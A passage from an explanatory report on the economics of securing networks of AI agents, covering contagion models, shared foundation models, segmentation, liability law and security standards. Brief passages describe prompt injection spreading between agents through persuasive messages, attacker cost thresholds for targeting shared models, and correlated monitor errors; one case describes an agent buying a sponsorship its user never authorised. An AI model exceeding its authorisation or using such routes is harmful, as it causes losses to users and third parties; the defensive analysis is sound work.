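In the model, an arrow runs from one firm to another wherever a compromise could spread in that direction. The contagion strength, t, is the share of a firm's risk that each arrow passes on. A firm's hazard is its expected number of compromises per year. It includes the risk that starts with the firm itself and the risk that arrives along every possible path, multiplied by t once for each arrow on the path.

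Each firm chooses c, the share of its own starting risk that it removes. The cost of prevention is convex, meaning that each further step costs more than the one before. Here it is κc²/2, where κ sets how expensive prevention is, so removing twice as much risk costs four times as much. Every firm has the same starting risk, λ, and loses the same amount, w, in each compromise. If nobody finds it best to remove all its risk, the results are:

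A firm's own choice: c = (wλ/κ) × private weight

Social optimum: c = (wλ/κ) × reach

A firm's reach is the expected number of compromises across the network that result from one compromise at that firm, including the original. Network researchers call this measure Katz centrality. It counts every path leading out from a firm and gives longer paths less weight. The private weight is the part of the reach that falls on the firm itself, which includes the original compromise and any that come back through its partners. The firm considers only this part when deciding how much to spend on security.

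In the running example, suppose the assistant has a two-way link with each of the three specialist agents, the specialists aren't linked to one another, and t is 0.2. A compromise at the assistant counts as 1 and causes another 0.2 at each specialist, or 0.6 in total. A fifth of that 0.6 returns to the assistant, adding 0.12, and each further cycle is 12% the size of the last. The assistant's private weight is therefore 1 + 0.12 + 0.12² + …, or 1.14. Its reach is 1.6 times as large, or 1.82, so its developer supplies 62.5% of the optimal prevention. Each specialist has a private weight of 1.05 and a reach of 1.36, so its developer supplies about 77%.

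Suppose each developer starts with a risk of 0.1 compromises a year, loses $1 million in each, and would have to spend $125,000 a year to remove all its own risk. The assistant's developer removes 45% of its risk when it should remove 73%. It spends about $26,000 a year instead of $66,000, or 39% of the optimum. The shortfall in spending is proportionally larger than the shortfall in risk removed because cost rises with the square of the share of risk removed.

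Moving all four developers to the optimum would cut expected losses by about $102,000 a year and raise spending by about $86,000, for a net saving of roughly $15,400. About 60% of that saving would come from extra prevention by the assistant's developer. That developer, which underinvests most, would be about $600 a year worse off and so would have a reason to oppose the change. Each of the other three would gain about $5,300.

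Cutting a link also narrows the gap. If the assistant's developer disconnects the mail agent, it supplies 71% of its new, lower optimum, and the travel and payments developers supply 80% of theirs. The mail developer supplies all of its optimum because it can no longer harm anyone else. The cut would save the four developers about $43,000 a year with each still choosing for itself, nearly three times as much as moving to the optimum with every link in place. But customers could no longer ask the assistant to send an itinerary, so the cut is worthwhile only if that service is worth less than $43,000 a year.

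Nagaraj and Lee give every arrow the same strength, but their algebra also works when strengths differ. The last column below uses the invented percentages from the earlier table of links and assumes that nothing harmful passes from the assistant to the travel agent.

| Developer | Share of optimal prevention with equal links | With the mail agent cut off | With the percentages from the table of links |
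|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 62.5% | 71% | 59% |
| Travel | 77% | 80% | 52% |
| Payments | 77% | 80% | 94% |
| Mail | 77% | 100% | 68% |

The travel developer now underinvests most in security. Half its risk crosses to the assistant, some of that continues to the other agents, and none returns. The payments developer sends back little except receipts, so it invests nearly its optimal amount. The maker of the fare-search tool is further upstream than the travel developer. If a breach of the tool had an 80% chance of spreading to the travel agent, its maker would invest only 39% of its optimum. An assessor should therefore check suppliers that send a lot to other agents and receive little back, as well as the firm at the centre.

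Indirect paths matter more in larger networks. Nagaraj and Lee tested the formula on a simulated network of 200 firms, averaging six outgoing arrows each, with a t of 0.12. A compromise at one firm would cause an average of 0.72 compromises elsewhere if only direct partners are counted, and 2.47 if every path is counted. Requiring each firm to supply its optimal prevention cut expected harm by 39.1%, before subtracting the cost of the extra prevention.

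These numbers do not measure any real network. Nagaraj and Lee chose their parameters to illustrate a mechanism and say that calibrating them is an unsolved problem. The table also assumes equal losses, but in the Lisbon booking the travel developer lost only a commission, which would make its shortfall worse than the table suggests. The paper is inconsistent about contagion, since its list of assumptions describes a single step while the theorem adds up all paths. Counting only one step would leave the assistant's developer at 62.5% but put the specialists' developers at 83%. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and gives their own views, not those of the Federal Reserve.

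### Coordination failure or pure external cost

The private weight depends only on the map and on t. If the assistant's developer doubles its prevention, the travel developer becomes safer, but the travel developer's next dollar of prevention saves exactly as much as before. Every firm therefore has a dominant strategy, and there is no better equilibrium to move to. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that getting the firms to agree on expectations would achieve nothing, because the whole problem is an external cost.

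This contradicts Kunreuther and Heal's interdependent security game, mainly because a firm in that game can suffer the loss only once. A careless partner can therefore make the firm's own protection pointless. Heal and Kunreuther give the example of Barings, a British bank bankrupted by a single trader in its Singapore branch, however careful its other divisions had been. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a second compromise causes as large a loss as the first, so prevention keeps its value.

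It matters less whether firms choose an amount of prevention or decide yes or no. The four developers who refused the $60,000 control had a yes-or-no choice, but they also had no coordination problem.

Economists call investments strategic complements when a firm gains more from investing if others invest too. *Supermodularity and Tipping* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2006) calls this "increasing differences" and identifies it as the condition that makes tipping possible. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (2016) defines investments as strategic substitutes when more effort by one firm makes its neighbours' effort less valuable to them.

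Developers free-ride when a partner's effort can substitute for their own. *BRAID* (Nowrouzi, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which this substitution is partial. In the simplest version, a developer that would make 10 units of effort alone makes only 8 if a partner makes 4, half of which also protects the developer. The effects can also alternate along a chain. More effort by the travel developer could lead the assistant's developer to do less, and the payments developer to do more in response.

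One way to tell these cases apart is to watch what happens when a developer improves its security for a reason unrelated to its partners. Suppose a large customer requires the assistant's developer to adopt a control. The travel developer's reaction is informative:

| Travel developer's spending | Likely problem | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Coordination failure | Getting enough partners to invest, by promises or subsidies |
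| Stays the same | Pure external cost | Changing each developer's costs or losses, requiring a minimum, or cutting links |
| Falls | Free-riding | The same measures, set high enough to allow for partners cutting back |

The comparison needs a control group of similar developers that have no link to the assistant. Otherwise, the assessor could mistake an industry-wide reaction to a widely reported breach for one firm following another. The assessor would also have to rule out a new clause in the travel developer's contract as the cause. Nagaraj and Lee raise a similar difficulty with AI agents that respond to each other. Researchers cannot tell such responses from the effects of a shared cause using overall figures, so they need some outside change in which agents can contact each other.

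Unchanged spending is weak evidence if partners account for little of the developer's risk. In the two-developer version of the security game, a partner's protection raised the maximum a developer would pay by only about a tenth, which an assessor could easily miss. Incident records are a more direct check. If firms that suffered two compromises lost about as much in the second as in the first, their losses are additive, and tipping is unlikely to work. Whether losses are additive may depend on the type of loss, even for the same developer.

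The reaction can also change as more firms invest. In Lelarge's model of an epidemic among computers, each computer has ten neighbours on average, and its chance of catching an infection from a neighbour is 50% without protection and 10% with it. Solving his equations with these values and a 1% chance of direct infection shows that protection lowers a computer's chance of infection by 36 percentage points when no others are protected. The benefit rises to about 53 points when 80% to 90% of computers are protected, then falls to 1 point when all the others are. An early subsidy could therefore start a wave of investment that stops before it reaches the last firms. If those firms pose a serious risk to others, they would need a separate reason to invest.

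Where the problem is purely an external cost, the size of the missing incentive can be calculated from the map. In the star-shaped example with equal links, each percentage point of risk that the assistant's developer removes saves it about $1,136 a year and saves the other three developers $682 in total. Charging the assistant's developer $682 for each percentage point that remains would lead it to choose the optimum. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) reaches a similar result for large networks, where suitable penalties or taxes make firms count the external cost. The charge for a specialist's developer would be only $318, so a single rate would not suit every developer.

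### The risk from a shared foundation model

A table of links does not show when agents depend on the same supplier, which may be the maker of a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that many developers build on. An attack that works on one agent may also work on others that run on the same model, even if the agents never communicate.

Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, so its expected loss is $10,000. If the failures are unrelated, the average loss per developer in the worst 5% of years approaches $10,000 as the number of developers grows. If a single fault in a shared model causes all the failures, that average is $200,000, however many developers there are. Insurers that cover many of these developers would then receive their claims all at once.

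The model's supplier may also underinvest. If it could pass a compromise to all four developers in the star, again with a strength of 0.2, and they couldn't pass one back, it would provide 46% of its optimal prevention. This assumes that the supplier would lose no more in a compromise than any of its customers. A real supplier would probably lose more because its whole business depends on the model, so its shortfall could be smaller.

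A shared model can also attract attackers. Suppose attacking it would cost $500,000, plus $300,000 in expected penalties, and would bring in $20,000 for every agent that uses it. Attacking one ordinary agent would cost $20,000 and bring in $60,000. A profit-seeking attacker would prefer the shared model only if more than 42 agents used it. If better security added $200,000 to the cost of attacking the model, that threshold would rise to 52 agents.

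Someone who wants to cause disruption may care less about costs. In an illustrative calculation by Nagaraj and Lee, an attacker seeking profit turns to the shared model once 36 agents use it, while one seeking disruption does so once five use it. They also let attackers choose how much effort to make, in which case the chance of a successful attack rises in proportion to the number of agents until success is certain. Until then, doubling the number of agents doubles both the chance of success and the number of victims, so expected losses quadruple. A developer that adopts a popular model therefore increases the risk to everyone already using it, and has no reason to take that into account.

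The prediction is plausible but hard to test. Nagaraj and Lee argue that past incidents are weak evidence about attacks on shared systems, because most come from criminals who prefer easier targets. If they are right, the incident record cannot confirm their prediction either. Sharing also has benefits, since a supplier that repairs a flaw can protect all its customers at once. The case for using several models depends on whether one attack would work on all of them. A technical exploit written for one system often fails on another, but a persuasive message may be more likely to work on several.

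Having many monitors does not solve the problem if they all run on the same model. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the readings of five monitors would reduce the variance of the error by 40% compared with using one, and adding more monitors could never bring that reduction above 50%. Monitors that use different models or examine different evidence would do better.

### When segmentation helps

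Segmentation divides a network into parts so that a compromise in one part cannot spread to another. Nagaraj and Lee simulated networks of thousands of agents in which each compromised agent infects two others on average. An outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the agents. Dividing the network into four equal, isolated segments limits an outbreak from one starting point to 20% of the agents, and using 16 segments limits it to 5%.

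An attacker with a foothold in all four segments could still reach 80%. Segmentation helps against such an attacker only if each foothold takes separate work, so the segments need separate credentials, identity systems and suppliers as well as separate networks. The victims of the Drift theft had separate Salesforce accounts, but a single supplier held tokens for hundreds of them.

Agents can also spread a compromise by persuasion. A compromised agent may send another a message that makes a harmful request look authorised, and the recipient may carry it out with its own valid permissions. Suppose each compromised agent infects an average of 0.8 others through shared tools and credentials, and another 0.4 through persuasive messages. An outbreak using either route alone would die out, because each compromise would lead to fewer than one more on average. With both routes, each compromise would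 lead to an average of 1.2 more, and an outbreak could reach about 31% of a large network.

This calculation assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the compromise by both routes. If it could pass on only the message, neither route would be strong enough to cause a large outbreak in this example. Nagaraj and Lee think the assumption usually holds where agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often writing something that other agents will read.

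The assistant's developer could apply this by splitting its product into two assistants, one for travel and payments and another for mail. If both used the same master token for the customer's accounts, a thief who stole it from either would have access to everything. Separate tokens would prevent that, but if the mail assistant could forward a stranger's email to the other assistant, a prompt injection in the email could still lead to a payment. The developer would also have to stop free text from passing between the assistants, perhaps by allowing only dates, prices and booking numbers in a fixed format.

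## Using liability to make developers pay for losses they pass on

Dividing a network limits how far a compromise can spread, but developers still have little reason to care about losses that fall on others. Liability gives them a reason by making them pay for those losses. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than required.

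In the earlier example, none of the four developers would buy a $60,000 control, because a careless developer bore only $40,000 of the $100,000 in yearly losses it caused. Under strict liability, it would also have to repay the $60,000 that its partners lost, so the control would save it $100,000 and it would buy the control. Strict liability works here because each loss is caused by a single developer that could have prevented it. When several developers protect the same system, the right rule depends on how their efforts combine.

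### A fine when efforts add up

For the total-effort case, Varian proposes fining whichever developer can reduce the risk most cheaply. The fine equals everyone else's losses from a failure. Let P be the probability that the system works, v₁ the developer's own gain when it does, v₂ the others' combined gain, x the developer's effort and c₁ the cost of a unit of effort. With the fine in place, the developer tries to maximise:

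v₁P − v₂(1 − P) − c₁x

The middle term is the expected fine. The developer now gains v₁ directly and saves v₂ in expected fines per unit increase in P, so it adds effort until (v₁ + v₂)P′ = c₁, which is also the condition for the social optimum. Here P′ is the rate at which P rises with effort.

Without liability, the three developers who pooled their monitoring reached 90% success. If the assistant's developer, one of the two with low costs, has to pay the others' combined loss of $2 million whenever the monitoring fails, it raises success to 97%, which is the optimum.

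Who receives the money affects how much effort developers make. If the other two developers receive it as compensation, as is usual under strict liability, a failure costs them nothing and they make no effort. This does no harm here, because the optimum requires no effort from them either. But Varian warns that the result is delicate. Overgenerous compensation could make a firm want to suffer a loss, and each failure could attract many claimants who all seek the maximum.

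Holding the wrong developer liable can be worse than having no liability. If the travel developer had to compensate the other two, they would stop monitoring, and it would stop at 87% success because its effort costs so much. The group's net gain would fall from $2.47 million to $1.79 million. A regulator that doesn't know whose costs are lowest could instead fine all three developers $2 million each after a failure and keep the money. The developer with the lowest costs would then do the work, since nobody would receive compensation for staying idle.

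### Why a shared key needs a negligence rule

With a shared key, where the lowest effort decides, the same three developers reached at best 60% success, against an optimum of 80%.

Strict liability fails badly in this example. If the assistant's developer must compensate the other developers for a theft, they have no reason to protect their own copies. A thief will then take one of those copies, so the assistant's developer gains nothing by protecting its own, and the chance of preventing a theft falls to zero.

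A fine paid to the state rather than as compensation does better but still misses the optimum. Suppose the travel developer, the weak link, has to pay $2 million after a theft. It will raise its effort until the probability of success reaches 87%, and the other two developers will match it. This exceeds the optimal 80% because the travel developer considers its partners' losses from a theft but not what they spend to match its effort. A fine of $1 million would produce the optimum, but a regulator could calculate that figure only if it knew every developer's costs.

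Negligence solves the problem by making liability depend on each developer's own effort. The court sets the required effort at the social optimum, which is 1.61 units for each developer in this example. After a theft, a developer has to pay the others' losses only if its effort fell short of that standard.

If the other two meet the standard and the travel developer does slightly less, it would save almost nothing on effort and take on a 20% chance of paying $2 million, an expected cost of $400,000. Doing much less would cost it even more. Anywhere below the standard, another unit of effort costs the developer $400,000 and is worth at least $600,000 to it in safer keys and avoided damages. It therefore raises its effort to 1.61 and stops there, because extra effort has no effect unless its partners also exceed the standard. The same reasoning keeps the other two at 1.61. Varian adds that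 other equilibria remain possible, but with the standard, each developer knows what to expect of the others.

| Rule | Success with pooled monitoring | Success with a shared key |
|---|---|---|
| No liability (best equilibrium) | 90% | 60% |
| Assistant's developer compensates the others | 97% | 0% |
| Travel developer compensates the others | 87% | 0% |
| Travel developer pays the state $2 million | 90% | 87% |
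| Negligence, with the standard at the optimum | 97% | 80% |

Varian notes that the argument for negligence works however efforts combine. But a court applying negligence has to know how much care was worth taking as well as the size of the loss, while a court applying strict liability needs to know only the size of the loss. If a court applying negligence set the standard for the shared key at 90% success instead of 80%, the travel developer would lose about $21,000 a year by complying and would do better to leave the network.

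Under a negligence rule, a careful developer can also ignore the losses that remain. At 80% success, thefts still cost the travel developer's two partners an expected $400,000 a year. The travel developer pays none of this, so it has too little reason to ask whether it needs a copy of the key. This matters if firms connect AI too widely as well as defend it too little, as they do in Choi's model.

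### What obstructs liability between agents

A court must connect a loss to someone's carelessness before either rule can work. The usual test in English law is whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's failure. Too many firms could be held responsible under this test in the Lisbon booking, because the $420 would have been safe if the travel developer had reviewed the update, the assistant had checked the account number, or the payments agent had confirmed who owned the account. When developers share a key, the test can leave nobody responsible. If two developers left their copies exposed and the thief could have used either, securing one copy would not have prevented the theft.

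*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) examines such problems. It is a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that explains how English law applies to new technology. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that the final version of the statement discusses the principle of material contribution. Suppose two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. A court may hold both responsible even if neither passes the "but for" test. English courts have mostly used the principle for industrial disease and clinical negligence, so it only arguably applies to a stolen key.

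*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that English private law can generally deal with accidental harm from AI. The taskforce did not settle how to treat agents that carry out multi-step tasks autonomously, or how to attribute damage when several AI systems in a supply chain contribute to it. The Lisbon booking raises both questions.

Contracts can settle some of this in advance. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that contracts will generally decide who pays within an AI supply chain, and that firms may divide the risk as they wish. Dividing risk by contract can be efficient. For example, if checking account owners costs the payments developer less than reviewing updates would cost the travel developer, the contract should leave the loss with the payments developer.

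The stronger party to a contract may push the loss onto a firm that can do little to prevent it. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to spot risks. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the customer. Caps on liability also weaken a developer's incentive to prevent losses. Suppose the payments developer can claim only against the assistant's developer, which can claim only against the travel developer. If each contract caps claims at $50,000, a $1 million loss costs the travel developer at most $50,000. People whose messages a thief reads usually have no contract with any of the firms.

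Some developers are also too small to pay the full damages. In the pooled-monitoring example, suppose the assistant's developer has only $500,000 that a court could take. A $2 million penalty then has the same effect as a $500,000 one, and success reaches 93% instead of 97%. A well-funded developer would respond the same way if it expected victims to trace only a quarter of failures to it. Courts could correct for untraced failures by quadrupling the damages to $8 million, but that would make no difference to the smaller firm. Liability is particularly hard to enforce against the makers of tools in a public registry, who may be hobbyists or people who never gave their real names.

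Joint and several liability lets the victim collect full damages from any one party at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, illustrates the rule with a firm that deployed an AI system and was 20% at fault for a $100,000 loss. If the user, who was 80% at fault, has no money, the firm pays the full $100,000. If the victim had been 10% at fault, the firm would have paid $90,000. The rule gives a wealthy developer a strong reason to check its partners or drop the risky ones, but it does not make a partner with no money more careful.

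The hardest obstacle may be that the loss is purely economic. The account diversion moved money without injuring anyone or damaging property. English courts usually allow a negligence claim for this kind of loss only where the two sides have a special relationship, as HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* notes. US courts often refuse such claims between strangers too. The payments developer may never have dealt with the travel developer, so it could be unable to recover its clearest loss, a refund with an exact dollar value.

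### The law in December 2026

The European Union has made the largest change. Its previous product liability rules date from 1985, and people disputed whether they covered software. The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces them and treats software as a product, whether it is sold alone or as part of something else. The maker is liable for harm from a defect even if it wasn't careless. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* made the start date one day earlier, so the new rules apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that older products stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. Developers change their agents often, so many existing agents may quickly come under the new rules.

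Several of the new rules would help the victim of an attack that crosses links. If more than one firm is liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it. A firm can't reduce what it owes by pointing out that a criminal exploited the flaw. Courts can order a firm to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof too difficult. An online marketplace can also be liable in some circumstances, according to the European Parliament's summary. But open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, and that probably includes many of the free tools in registries.

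The directive nevertheless wouldn't let the customer or the payments developer claim the $420 stolen in the Lisbon booking. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the victim didn't use for work. A customer could claim, for example, if a compromised mail agent deleted their family photographs. The directive therefore strengthens the incentive to secure an agent that controls a car or a medical device far more than the incentive to secure one that passes on payment details.

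A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of the remaining claims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people bring negligence claims over AI. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a firm's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Each member state's law therefore still governs negligence claims over AI agents.

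Britain still has its Consumer Protection Act 1987, and Whittaker says software alone is unlikely to count as "goods" under it. The Law Commission plans to review the act, including its treatment of software.

The United States has no general federal statute on liability for AI agents, so most claims depend on state law. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that the Restatement, an influential summary of US law, ties product liability to tangible property. Courts don't always apply that limit strictly, and in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot app. California's AB 316, which Yao (2026) describes in *Acting with AI*, stops a firm that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law doesn't specify how several firms should share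 a loss.

California is also testing a different route. According to Blycha and colleagues, it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The state wants civil penalties, which, like Varian's fine and unlike compensation, don't go to the victims. Developers themselves find the law unclear. In its stock market listing documents, Anthropic tells investors that it may face claims over its agents' autonomous actions even if the customer configured or supervised the agent.

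### Rival ways of dividing a loss

Researchers disagree about how courts should assign responsibility when several firms are involved. Yao would use the log of an interaction between a user and an agent to find the point where events departed from what the user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised it to contact people but not to buy a sponsorship. Yao would also require developers to build agents that check the user's limits, confirm uncertain steps and keep proper records.

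In the Lisbon booking, the method would identify the reply in which the account number changed. But the evidence would be spread across four firms' logs, and the travel developer would hold the most incriminating log.

Mukherjee and Chang propose a wider analysis, based on a graph of the people, firms and AI systems involved. Each system would be judged by its goals, what it could predict and its safety measures. A court would use the graph to apportion blame among developers, the firms that adapted or deployed their systems, and users. The graph could cover a chain of agents, but it would require expert evidence about each one. That would be out of proportion to a $420 loss, but it might not be if a single lawsuit covered thousands of similar losses.

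Dividing a loss in proportion to blame can also weaken the incentive to prevent it. When pooled monitoring fails, the three developers lose $3 million in total. If a court split that loss equally, each would pay $1 million, the same amount it would have lost anyway, and monitoring would still succeed 90% of the time. If the court put half the loss on the assistant's developer, the success rate would rise to 93%. It would reach 97% only if a developer expected to bear the whole loss. A negligence rule can create that expectation, because a developer that falls short of the standard while its partners comply pays the whole loss. A clear minimum standard like the one Yao proposes may therefore improve security more than dividing blame precisely.

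Another approach is to give the victim one firm to sue and let the firms divide the loss among themselves. English law already does this in a few settings. In Bishop and Richards-Gaskin's example, a hospital trust can't avoid liability to a patient by blaming the outside developer of a faulty diagnostic tool, but it can seek a contribution from that developer afterwards. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating groups of agents somewhat like companies. This suits a group that works together regularly better than four agents that came together for one booking, since someone would still have to decide who belonged to the group and how its members split the damages.

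Blycha and colleagues propose a public registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, and they want organisations to refuse to deal with unregistered agents. This would help when a tool's maker is unknown, though it wouldn't establish who had been careless. They acknowledge that the registry becomes more useful as a larger share of participants register, so registration could suffer from the same coordination problem as interdependent security.

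A court could also make a careless firm hand over what it gained. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes proposals to do this through unjust enrichment, a doctrine that applies to profits made unfairly at others' expense. In the four-developer example, taking away the $60,000 a developer saved by skipping the control would make skipping it unprofitable, and the court wouldn't need to value anyone else's losses. It is uncertain whether courts would treat money saved on security as that kind of profit.

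### Evidence from breach disclosure laws

Victims can't sue over a breach they never hear about. In 2003, California began requiring firms to tell people about breaches of their personal data, and every other US state had followed by 2018. The states acted at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't.

In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated the effect of state disclosure laws using identity theft reports that consumers made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They controlled for fixed differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year, and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

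It is unclear from this result how much of the improvement came from better security. A disclosure law can lead firms to protect data more carefully, but it also gives customers a warning to watch their accounts or freeze their credit. Consumers' reports are an imperfect count of identity theft, too. A new law may make people more likely to report it, which would make the law look less effective than it was.

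In *More than a Suspect*, Bisogni and Asghari (2020) found that disclosure laws still slightly reduced identity theft from 2005 to 2017. They also found that breaches and identity theft appeared correlated across states mainly because states with larger populations have more of both. Murciano-Goroff (2019) looked more directly at firms' behaviour by tracking the web server software that US organisations used. After California's law, firms there ran slightly newer versions, which suggests that the law had a small effect on security.

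Disclosure therefore seems to help, but not enough to close a large gap in spending. Disclosure laws also wouldn't cover many losses between agents. For example, a false account number can divert payments without exposing any personal data, and most of these laws wouldn't require the travel developer to tell anyone.

### The US chip card liability shift

Card payments provide stronger evidence that changing who bears a loss can change firms' security. A criminal can copy the magnetic stripe on a card and make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copied code is useless later. But this protection works only if the issuing bank has put a chip on the card and the shop has a terminal that reads chips.

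Before October 2015, the issuing bank usually bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in a US shop, so most shops had little reason to buy chip terminals. On 1 October 2015, Visa, Mastercard and other card networks changed their rules. If only one side, the issuer or the shop, had adopted chips, the loss now fell on the side that hadn't. If both had, or neither had, it generally stayed with the issuer. When the loss fell on the shop's side, the shop's bank formally owed the money but usually passed the cost on to the shop.

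Suppose chips would cost an issuer and a shop $30,000 a year each, and would prevent $100,000 a year in counterfeit fraud if both adopted them. Under the old rule, the shop would pay $30,000 and save nothing, so it wouldn't adopt chips, and the issuer's chips would be useless. The table shows each side's yearly cost under the new rule.

| | Shop accepts chips | Shop does not |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer adopts chips | Issuer $30,000; shop $30,000 | Issuer $30,000; shop $100,000 |
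| Issuer does not | Issuer $100,000; shop $30,000 | Issuer $100,000; shop $0 |

The issuer now does better by adopting chips, whether or not the shop does. Once the issuer has adopted them, the shop bears the whole loss if it hasn't, so it does better by adopting them too. The rule works like Varian's negligence standard, with the chip as the required level of care. It also removes the problem of who goes first, because the issuer can escape the loss without waiting for the shop.

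The shift didn't force shops to upgrade, but many did. Visa reported that the number of US merchant locations accepting its chip cards rose from about 392,000 in September 2015 to more than 3.1 million in December 2018. At merchants that had upgraded, the value of counterfeit fraud was 76% lower in December 2018 than in September 2015. That comparison has no control group, and Visa had promoted the change. Some of the fraud may have moved to shops that still used stripes.

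The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) shows that in-person card fraud fell 21% between 2015 and 2016, from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion. Over the same year, fraud in remote payments, most of them online, rose 34%, from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The total rose by about $400 million.

The shift may still have worked, because online shopping was growing anyway. If remote fraud would have risen by 15% without the shift, about $660 million of the increase was displacement, which would have cancelled out 86% of the fall in fraud in shops. If it would have risen by 34%, there was no displacement. The national totals don't show how much fraud was displaced, but displacement is plausible because a chip doesn't protect a card number typed into a website.

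### Which agent links resemble card payments

The card networks could shift the loss because every issuer and every shop's bank had already agreed to their rules. The networks could also settle disputes and move the money without a lawsuit. Agent protocols have no equivalent, since using MCP or A2A doesn't commit a developer to paying anyone. Blycha and colleagues quote a payments industry association that found no agreed standard in the Asia-Pacific region for who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate. The assistant's developer could write a similar rule into its contracts with the other three firms, but it wouldn't apply to the maker of the fare-search tool.

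A card transaction also leaves a record of whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal read it, so both sides can usually see which side failed to use the chip. A log can show some controls on agent links just as clearly, including whether an Agent Card had a valid signature, whether a token had expired, and whether the payments agent checked an account owner's name, but it can't easily show whether a developer reviewed a tool update carefully or just clicked "approve".

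The chip was also a proven remedy for counterfeiting. The login registration flaw in many MCP servers similarly has known fixes, so a rule that shifted losses to operators who haven't applied them might work well. Prompt injection has no comparable fix, so a developer could meet any realistic screening standard and still pass on a false account number.

Counterfeit card fraud costs a known sum, and a bank backs each shop. A diverted payment through a payments agent is similar if the firm at fault can pay. But the loss from a stolen mailbox has no agreed value, and many of the victims are outsiders. The best place to try a liability shift is therefore probably a payment link between established firms. For example, whoever supplied the account details could bear the loss if it hadn't verified them, and the payments developer could bear it if it had ignored a failed check. Attackers might then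 target mailboxes instead, just as card fraud may have moved online.

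## Setting a security standard and getting it adopted

The card networks could shift losses onto shops without chip readers because everyone could see what adequate care required. Most agent links have no such benchmark. A security standard supplies one by setting out in writing the controls each developer should have in place before it connects. A standard can also change what developers do before anything goes wrong, whereas liability works only after a loss, and only if the victim can trace the loss to a developer with money to pay.

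### What a standard adds to liability

None of the four developers in the running example would buy a $60,000 control that saved it only $40,000. Suppose the assistant's developer refuses to connect to any firm without the control. Going without the control would save the travel developer a net $20,000 a year, so it will comply if the connection earns it more than that. Because the penalty is lost business, no court has to value anyone's losses, and the rule works even on a developer with no assets.

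A standard can also help partners identify careful firms. The travel developer's lapses cost each partner $20,000 a year, so each would pay a little more to deal with a careful firm. But a partner can't see whether the travel developer reviews its updates, and a careless firm can make the same promise as a careful one. If an inspector could certify that the reviews take place, three partners paying an extra $7,000 each would cover the travel developer's $20,000 shortfall, and each partner would still be $13,000 better off. Certification would make this bargain possible, but it could still fail because each partner would prefer the other two to pay.

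A published standard can sometimes work without a penalty. In the two-developer game with protection costing 185, a standard that both had publicly accepted could serve as the believable promise each needed from the other before investing. If protection cost 220, someone would have to enforce the standard.

### What a standard costs

An inspector can only check what leaves evidence, so a standard tends to reward developers for documenting security measures. For example, a developer could tick a box marked "screens incoming cards" whether it screened them with the weakest or the strongest model in the Agent Card test.

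Certificates can even attract untrustworthy firms. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that carried a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe with websites that didn't, and found that the certified ones were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Honest sites had less need of a seal, and TRUSTe did little to check the sites that paid it for certification.

Standards also go out of date. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting website certificates that depend on P-256, a type of signing key that certificate issuers had used for years. Visitors to a site that still uses such a certificate will see a full-page warning. Standards for agents may go out of date faster, because developers frequently replace the models inside their agents, and a new model can resist old attacks while being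 vulnerable to new ones.

Fixed costs burden small firms most. A $50,000 yearly audit costs a firm with $100 million in sales 0.05% of its revenue, but costs a firm with $500,000 in sales 10%. If small firms leave the market, the remaining developers may depend on the same few suppliers, which increases the risk of correlated losses.

A single minimum also works poorly when firms pose different risks. In the star-shaped network with equal links, the assistant's developer should remove 73% of its own risk and each specialist's developer about 55%. Requiring exactly those amounts would save the group $15,400 a year. The next table applies the same formulas to a uniform minimum.

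| Minimum share of own risk that every developer must remove | Yearly saving for the group |
|---|---|
| None | $0 |
| 59% | $12,300 |
| 73% | $3,000 |
| 80% | –$9,600 |

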